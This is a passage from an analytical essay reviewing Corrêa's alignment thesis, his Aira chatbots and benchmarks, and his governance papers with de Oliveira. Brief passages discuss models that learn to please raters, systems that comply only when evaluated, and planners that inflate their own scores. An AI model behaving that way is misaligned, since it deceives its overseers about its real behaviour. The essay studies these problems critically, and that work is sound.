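σ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the filter counts. The comparison with doing nothing has gone, so the formula captures whether text looks harmful and not what the text does to anyone. Such a filter could stop the chatbot from answering the question about its name with a slur. A filter for toxic language would let through a friendly claim to be a woman called Maria, and Corrêa concedes that protecting honesty probably requires something other than deep learning.

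This condition is based on the idea that people have already arranged their environment to suit themselves, so machines should be slow to change it. That is sensible for vases but not for a caste rule, which suits only some of the people who live under it. Corrêa partly avoids the problem by taking his working example, a ban on harm and discrimination, from principles that many published AI guidelines share.

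### The Aira models

Corrêa tried out the second and third conditions on a series of chatbots, also called Aira. He fine-tuned openly available language models in English and Portuguese, with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They were small even for 2024, so other researchers could repeat the work cheaply. The example conversations came from existing chatbots such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, in three datasets of about 41,000, 81,000 and 50,000 examples.

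He tested the English models on three benchmarks. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common falsehoods. The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning, and higher scores are better on all three.

| Original model | ARC | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
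| GPT-2, 124M | 21.84 → 24.57 | 43.62 → 48.62 | 40.67 → 41.02 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 27.05 → 27.56 | 41.49 → 53.19 | 40.76 → 38.53 |
| GPT-2, 774M | 25.94 → 28.75 | 38.71 → 56.70 | 40.85 → 41.33 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 30.29 → 28.92 | 41.70 → 56.60 | 38.54 → 41.16 |
| OPT, 125M | 22.78 → 24.65 | 55.21 → 56.27 | 42.88 → 49.11 |
| OPT, 350M | 23.97 → 25.00 | 56.91 → 57.55 | 41.00 → 42.13 |
| OPT, 1.3B | 29.69 → 28.41 | 54.36 → 56.70 | 38.68 → 46.59 |
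| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 30.89 → 25.26 | 42.13 → 51.59 | 39.55 → 50.81 |

ToxiGen scores rose for all eight models. TruthfulQA scores rose for seven and fell for the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, although Corrêa writes that both improved across the board. ARC scores fell for the three models with more than a billion parameters, which he takes as a sign that alignment can weaken some of a model's other abilities.

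The evidence for that is thin. Most ARC questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25, and no model reached 31. In the software he used for ToxiGen, a model classifies each statement as hateful or not, so guessing would score about 50. This also tests whether a model recognises abuse rather than how often it produces it.

Corrêa had the resources to apply DPO only to the smallest Aira. Its ToxiGen score rose from 48.62 to 54.79, TruthfulQA from 41.02 to 42.61 and ARC from 24.57 to 24.66. The training data came from a set of 35,000 requests, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. He recruited no human raters. Some comparisons came from existing datasets, and for the answers he had generated himself, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project picked the winners. On a separate set of comparisons, that model's choices matched people's 59% of the time and those of Corrêa's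 own reward model 55%, where chance would give 50%. The "human preferences" in the second condition were therefore partly a model's inaccurate predictions of what people prefer.

His filters for toxic language did better, at least in English, where the filter classified 92.05% and 91.63% of the texts in two test sets correctly. The Portuguese version, trained on less data, scored 70.36% and 74.04%. He trained another filter to prefer refusals when someone asks, for example, how to break into a car. It picked the preferred answer in 61.56% of test pairs.

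In an online demonstration, Aira drafts several answers, the reward model ranks them, and a filter removes the unsafe ones. If the filter removes them all, the user gets a standard reply. Corrêa reports no benchmark scores for the complete system.

### Are the conditions necessary and sufficient?

The central claim of *Dynamic Normativity* is that any learning-based alignment process which cannot fulfil the conditions will fail to produce an aligned system. With N for the four necessary conditions, S for the three sufficient ones and A for an aligned system, the claim is

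¬(N ∧ S) → ¬A

This is equivalent to A → (N ∧ S), which makes all seven conditions necessary but does not make them sufficient. That would require (N ∧ S) → A. Elsewhere Corrêa says that, once the necessary conditions hold, a system is aligned to the degree that it satisfies the other three. That is more plausible, but he doesn't specify the point at which a process counts as having failed.

The conditions are probably not jointly sufficient. Corrêa deals only with outer alignment (giving the training process the right objective), not inner alignment (getting the trained model to pursue that objective). A chatbot could earn a perfect reward and still have learned to please its raters instead of helping them. Corrêa writes that his models learned to produce text that scores well, not to be polite.

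*Norms at a Price* (2026) makes a stronger version of this argument, that scoring behaviour selects for systems that comply when they are being evaluated. It proposes designing systems so that they cannot take strictly forbidden actions, and relying on training and oversight where the rules are vague. Corrêa's external filter, which he says critics could call a "smart cage", partly does this, but the filter is itself a neural network, and users can trick it.

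Some of the conditions are easier to defend as necessary than others. A learning system is unlikely to respect human values if nothing in its training reflects them, but training can reflect them without using preferences. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), an assistant should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and people's judgments about harmlessness derive from such standards. A developer could train a chatbot on the written rule that it must never claim to be human, without asking anyone to rank its answers. Corrêa could count the rule as a preference, but then almost any training with a moral purpose would meet the condition. Guardrails are necessary only because current training methods are unreliable, and other possible methods may not be.

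The experiments do not test the central claim. To test it, Corrêa would have had to train otherwise identical systems, each missing one condition, and see which went wrong. He instead compared models before and after fine-tuning, which shows only that fine-tuning changed their scores. He also never combined real people's rankings, so he did not test the first condition. He admits that his implementation does not solve value alignment. The conditions are more useful as questions to put to a developer, such as whose preferences went into the training and what happens when the training fails.

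### Values that change

In the thesis, "dynamic" refers mainly to how people and their environment shape one another. Corrêa's next paper on the subject, which he wrote with three colleagues but without de Oliveira, is about values that change over time. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, want to keep people in charge of an AI whose work is too complex for them to check. They propose a repeating procedure:

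1. Developers retrain an AI of roughly human ability on people's current judgments.
2. A more capable AI, the planner, splits a hard task into pieces.
3. The human-level AI solves each piece and scores the result.
4. The planner puts the pieces together, and a separate program checks that the whole is correct.
5. The planner learns from the correctness score plus the sum of the scores for the pieces.

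The weak point is the fourth step. To book a dinner, a system might ask each guest for their favourite restaurants, find one that suits everybody and reserve a table. If it combines the same harmless pieces in the wrong order, it reserves a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then looks for one they all like. Mai and colleagues hope that good pieces will usually make a good whole, and suggest restricting how the planner may combine them to make this more likely. They present a plan but no experiments. The fifth step, as written, also lets a planner score higher by cutting a task into more pieces than it needs, if the scores are positive.

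The procedure allows for changing values. If people came to dislike chatbots with human names, developers would retrain the human-level AI and the planner would adapt in the next round. But Mai and colleagues do not explain how to combine the judgments of people who disagree, which was the purpose of the first condition in the thesis.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from a possibility that Corrêa set aside in the thesis, that AI might change what people value. They argue that people have several layers of preferences, from passing urges to lasting values, and form them partly through the technology they use. Even a question can alter a preference. People think better of a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Kanwal and Tran therefore take alignment to mean governing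 how AI influences people's preferences over time. Those preferences should change only in ways that people endorse on reflection, and without manipulation.

The two proposals would handle a friendly chatbot differently. Suppose it gives itself a name and remembers its users' birthdays, and after a year many lonely users want it to behave like a close friend. Under the 2025 procedure, developers would train this new preference into the system without checking whether the chatbot had caused it. Kanwal and Tran would want to know how the preference arose and whether users stand by it after thinking it over.

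They explain the problem better, because a system that creates wants and then satisfies them would look perfectly aligned by any measure of satisfaction. But their approach is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and a chatbot that steers users away from unhealthy wants is also influencing them.

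## Guidelines, Brazilian cases and the pandemic as grounds for democratic governance

Developers who want a machine to respect human values need to know whose values count and who may overrule them. Corrêa and de Oliveira took up these questions in their governance papers before Corrêa finished his thesis. They want the public to decide, and they want its decisions backed by binding law.

### The case against voluntary guidelines

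Corrêa and de Oliveira make this case most directly in *Good AI for the Present of Humanity*, first posted online in July 2020. By then, companies, ministries and associations had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, mostly lists of principles such as transparency and privacy. Corrêa and de Oliveira think these lists do more to market the industry than to restrain it, since a company can ignore them without legal consequences.

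Their main evidence is a 2018 controlled study in which Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers moral dilemmas from software work. The researchers tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, would affect the answers, and found no evidence that it did.

That is a good reason to doubt that reading a code improves anyone's judgment. It is a weaker reason to doubt that guidelines are useful for governance, because a single developer seldom decides what a company sells. A guideline can also give a worried employee something to cite, or legislators a first draft. The EU's AI Act, for example, drew on ethics guidelines that an expert group had written for the European Commission.

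Corrêa and de Oliveira also object to what the guidelines leave out. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff reviewed 22 of them and found that only nine mentioned labour rights or technological unemployment, and two mentioned the lack of diversity in the AI industry. Corrêa and de Oliveira accept that aligning future systems matters, but ask who will still be around to benefit. Brazil had more than a million Uber drivers and, by one union's count, 1.85 million motorcycle couriers. In May 2020 the Laureate group, which owned several Brazilian universities, dismissed more than 90 professors and replaced them with monitors and automated marking tools.

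Some of their figures are wrong. They write that the couriers make up 30% of Brazil's workforce, which would mean Brazil has only about six million workers, fewer than half the number they give for the unemployed. They also say that technology will eliminate 47% of American occupations within 20 years. The study they cite, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, made the weaker claim that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They ask why companies automate driving but not management. Language models have since made it possible to automate office work too, but who should receive the gains is still unsettled.

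### Policing in Rio de Janeiro

Corrêa and de Oliveira use Brazilian cases to argue that marginalised people suffer first when a technology goes wrong. In October 2019 Sérgio Moro, then minister of justice, issued an order promoting facial recognition and video monitoring to modernise the police. They cite a report by Rio de Janeiro's public defender's office that found at least 58 cases of false "photographic recognition" between June 2019 and March 2020. Innocent people went to prison, and 70% of those wrongly accused were black.

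In Brazilian police stations, photographic recognition usually means that a victim or witness picks a suspect out of a set of photographs. Corrêa and de Oliveira give no evidence that software made any of the 58 identifications, so the cases are not evidence of mistakes by facial recognition software. They do show who is harmed by mistaken identifications in Rio, and so who would probably be harmed by a machine's mistakes.

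A second figure, which does concern software, is that 90.5% of the people Brazilian police arrested using facial recognition and video monitoring in 2019 were black. Interpreting it requires knowing the share of black people among those arrested by other means, and who lives where the cameras are. If black people were overrepresented on the police's list of wanted people, even error-free software would lead to disproportionate arrests, which would also be unjust but could not be fixed by better software.

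They add a case from abroad to argue that companies try out risky technology in poorer countries. Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, worked on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, where data protection was weak. Corrêa and de Oliveira describe both as trials for its work on Brexit and for Donald Trump, but the Kenyan election came after both votes. Their observation that the company collapsed only after its conduct in Britain and the United States came to light supports their argument better.

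### A treaty, prosecutions and public votes

They propose an international treaty that would include the United States, China and the European Union. It would defend the interests expressed by the majority in each country and uphold human rights everywhere. An impartial body, such as the International Criminal Court or the International Court of Justice, could prosecute companies from member countries for crimes against humanity. These crimes would include using autonomous weapons on people, automating the oppression of a population and making work insecure on a massive scale. Companies could be forced to close, and their owners could spend up to 30 years in prison.

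Neither court could do this under its present rules. Article 34 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice allows only states to be parties to a case. Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, limits that court to trying natural persons. It could try a chief executive, but it could not try the company or close it down.

The choice of crime is a further obstacle. Article 7 of the Rome Statute covers acts such as murder, enslavement and persecution when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, under the policy of a state or organisation, and the accused must know of the attack. An executive who knowingly supplied face-matching software for rounding up a minority might be liable, but one who paid couriers badly would not. Corrêa and de Oliveira recognise that the law would have to change, and suggest a new right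 to "Protection against Technological Exploitation and Violence". But a new right does not create a new crime, so the court's list of crimes would also have to be amended. Such an amendment binds only the members that accept it, and the United States and China are not members.

National courts look more promising. French judges have allowed the cement company Lafarge to be charged with complicity in crimes against humanity over payments to armed groups in Syria. A treaty on AI could require its members to make companies liable under national law, as the OECD's convention against bribery does for bribes to foreign officials.

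In the PDF of the paper, Corrêa and de Oliveira announce three points but label only two. The third appears in the journal's web version and is the most democratic, since it requires the public to validate AI technologies before companies deploy them. Corrêa and de Oliveira also want open-source development to be the industry's default, so that outsiders can inspect and share the work. These two demands are in tension, because a public vote against a model comes too late once a company has released it for anyone to download.

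People could hardly vote on every new product. Corrêa and de Oliveira looked at Decide Madrid, which lets residents vote on public spending, and Chile's Senador Virtual, which asks citizens about bills in the senate. They conclude that people have enough access to voting but too little time and attention for hundreds of decisions. They propose augmented democracy, in which AI helps citizens take part, for instance by learning and combining their preferences. This would give the makers of the voting system influence over the rules for their own industry. The AI would also have to predict people's preferences accurately, which the reward model behind Corrêa's chatbots did not do.

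They concede that a popular vote can produce discriminatory rules. In a city afraid of crime, a majority might well approve police cameras that mostly harm a minority. The treaty's commitment to human rights is supposed to prevent this, but they leave open how far an international body could go in overruling a local majority.

### What 200 guidelines contain

In 2021, Corrêa and de Oliveira relied on other people's reviews to claim that half the world had no part in writing AI's principles. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) makes its own count from 200 documents. De Oliveira is the last of its eleven authors. In *Meet the authors*, an interview about the project, Corrêa, Galvão and Santos (2023) say that the idea was Corrêa's and that RAIES, the network de Oliveira coordinates, funded the research. The review is therefore better evidence of the work de Oliveira supported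 than of his own views.

The team started from two public collections, one of 167 documents and one of 90, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. They included documents in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Each member read a share of the documents and recorded the publisher, country, year, principles and other features. One person then checked all 200 documents to make the coding consistent. The team grouped similar principles and kept a group separate only if it had more than ten mentions, which left 17 groups.

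The coding depended heavily on judgment. Galvão recalls that a document might promise to care about "your personal data" without using the word "privacy", and the readers had to agree that this counted. Having a single final reader makes the coding uniform, but it repeats that reader's mistakes across the whole sample. The team did not report how often two readers agreed, though it published the data so that others could check.

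Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI* lists the five most common principles: transparency (82.5%), security (78%), justice (75.5%), privacy (68.5%) and accountability (67%). Labour rights, sustainability and truthfulness were among the least common, which supports the complaint about neglected subjects.

The agreement is partly just a matter of shared wording. One document in the sample defines fairness as opportunity for everyone, another as the absence of unjust harm. A hiring program that rejected all applicants without a degree might meet the second definition but not the first. Most documents hold developers accountable for what a system does, but some extend accountability to users and even to algorithms. Even real agreement among publishers would not make a principle valid by de Oliveira's own standard, which requires that the people affected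 could accept it. Governments and private companies each wrote about a quarter of the documents, and the team mentions none written by couriers or prisoners.

The regional counts were very uneven:

| Region | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 69 | 34.5% |
| Western Europe | 63 | 31.5% |
| East Asia | 23 | 11.5% |
| Latin America | 7 | 3.5% |
| Africa | 1 | 0.5% |

Brazil accounts for three of the Latin American documents. Corrêa and colleagues admit that their method may have missed a lot. China publishes more AI research than the United States but supplied only 11 documents, and the team could not read Chinese. They also note that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had laws on data protection and privacy, which a search for AI guidelines would not find.

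However, language cannot explain the Latin American figure, because the team read Spanish and Portuguese and had good reason to look for Brazilian documents. The review therefore supports a modest version of the earlier claim, namely that the Global South wrote few of the guidelines that circulate internationally. It does not establish the claim, made in an open letter that Galvão quotes in the interview, that "virtually the entire Global South is outside the debate". All 193 members of UNESCO, most of them in the Global South, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Adopting a text is a weaker form of influence than drafting it, but it still counts as taking part in the debate.

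The review gives firmer support to the complaint that guidelines lack force. About 98% of the documents offered non-binding guidance, while nine (4.5%) proposed binding rules; some did both. All nine came from governments, but fewer than one in five government documents proposed anything binding. Most of the sample dates from 2017 to 2019, however, and the law has changed since. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. In Brazil, the Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, but it still needed the approval of the Chamber of Deputies.

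Corrêa and colleagues also call the neglect of long-term risks alarming, because under 2% of the documents dealt with them. That figure includes only documents exclusively about long-term risks. Another 52% combined short-term and long-term concerns, although the team's examples of these range from human extinction to out-of-date schools.

### Forecasts of advanced AI

The third joint work, Corrêa and de Oliveira's *Singularity and Coordination Problems* (2021), is about long-term risk. They ask whether AI might soon surpass human intelligence, an event they call the Singularity, and whether the world could manage it. They finished the paper in December 2020 and later reissued it in a Brazilian history journal (de Oliveira and Corrêa, 2023), with the order of their names reversed and the forecasts unchanged.

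Those forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 170 experts, the typical respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers, who gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. Both surveys predate large language models. When Grace's team asked again in 2023, respondents put the 50% date earlier, at 2047.

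Corrêa and de Oliveira misreport one result when they write that 33% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected the outcome to be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The respondents actually gave such an outcome an average probability of about one in three. The misreported figure would mean that the field was split, whereas the average means that even many who expected a good outcome saw a serious risk.

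They also use an economic argument from Michael Kremer, that more people produce more ideas, which support more people. In a simplified version, output Y grows as

dY/dt = kY²

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀). Real output cannot become infinite, so the trend must break at some point, and the formula cannot show that superhuman AI will follow. Corrêa and de Oliveira expect technology and population to diverge when population peaks around 2100.

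They think that once the theory is ready, a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could complete the work, at about $80 billion a year. Private investment soon exceeded that amount. AI companies in the United States received over $90 billion in 2021, according to the 2023 review.

To show how few developers cared about safety, they use a 2017 survey by Seth Baum of 45 projects to build advanced AI. They count 13 with active or moderate work on safety, two that dismissed the need for it and 30 that did not specify their position. Their table has 14 in the first group, which leaves 29 unspecified. The count also gives every project equal weight, although DeepMind and OpenAI, which were in the active group, went on to build some of the most capable systems, and several other projects in the survey were small academic efforts. A low count was therefore a poor guide to the danger,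 and projects listed as active may still have done too little safety work.

### Lessons from the pandemic

Corrêa and de Oliveira expect advanced AI to arrive gradually, in what researchers call a slow takeoff. That should leave time to respond, but they doubt that governments would use it. They take their reasons from Victoria Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, an essay by an AI safety researcher who calls it "fairly speculative". She identifies three failures:

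- Institutions did not learn enough from experience. SARS had killed 774 people after 2002, but the lessons did not carry over to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Safeguards that work on today's AI may likewise fail on more capable systems.
- Most Western governments wasted the warning they had. They could have bought masks and built up testing while the virus was spreading in China.
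- Agreement that the problem was serious came late. Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, called the disease a "little flu". People who wanted early action looked hysterical, as people who warn about AI often do.

From this Corrêa and de Oliveira conclude that a lack of global coordination may be humanity's "only and true" existential risk. They call the evidence weak, and it is too weak to support that conclusion. Poor coordination makes a dangerous virus or machine harder to deal with, but it isn't an existential risk without such a danger. Krakovna claims only that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

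The analogy with the pandemic is also imperfect. Hardly anyone gained from the spread of the virus, whereas companies and governments expect to gain from being first with advanced AI, which should make cooperation harder. But a virus spreads by itself, while a few large companies train the most advanced models using rare chips and huge data centres, all of which a government can inspect. A two-month delay was disastrous in early 2020, but might matter little if AI develops over several years.

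Governments also did better later. Scientists produced vaccines within a year, although poorer countries waited longer for them, which would have supported the argument about the Global South. The 2023 reissue mentions neither the vaccines nor the longer wait. In a later comment on her essay, Krakovna notes that countries generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, and hopes that institutions can improve with practice. She also gives examples of repeated mistakes, such as Britain's delay in locking down against the Alpha variant. Practice with small AI accidents might therefore help if large ones are similar. Corrêa was less worried by 2023. In the interview, he called the climate crisis a truly existential threat and said that it deserved far more attention than language models.

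The pandemic paper also raises a problem for the 2021 plan. If governments could not agree to stock up on masks, they are unlikely to agree to hand over the owners of their most valuable companies for trial. Public validation has a similar problem with speed, since Krakovna's point is that someone had to act before most people were convinced. It would work better for holding back new products than for ordering an emergency shutdown, because if nothing can go on sale until the public approves, delay is the safe outcome.

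Recent events suggest that states can coordinate, though slowly and on weak terms. At a Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and Brazil, signed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement after three years of talks, but left the rules for sharing pathogens to a later annex. Autonomous weapons are a more relevant test because Corrêa and de Oliveira wanted their use against people treated as a crime against humanity. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention that works by consensus, so a few states can block binding rules.
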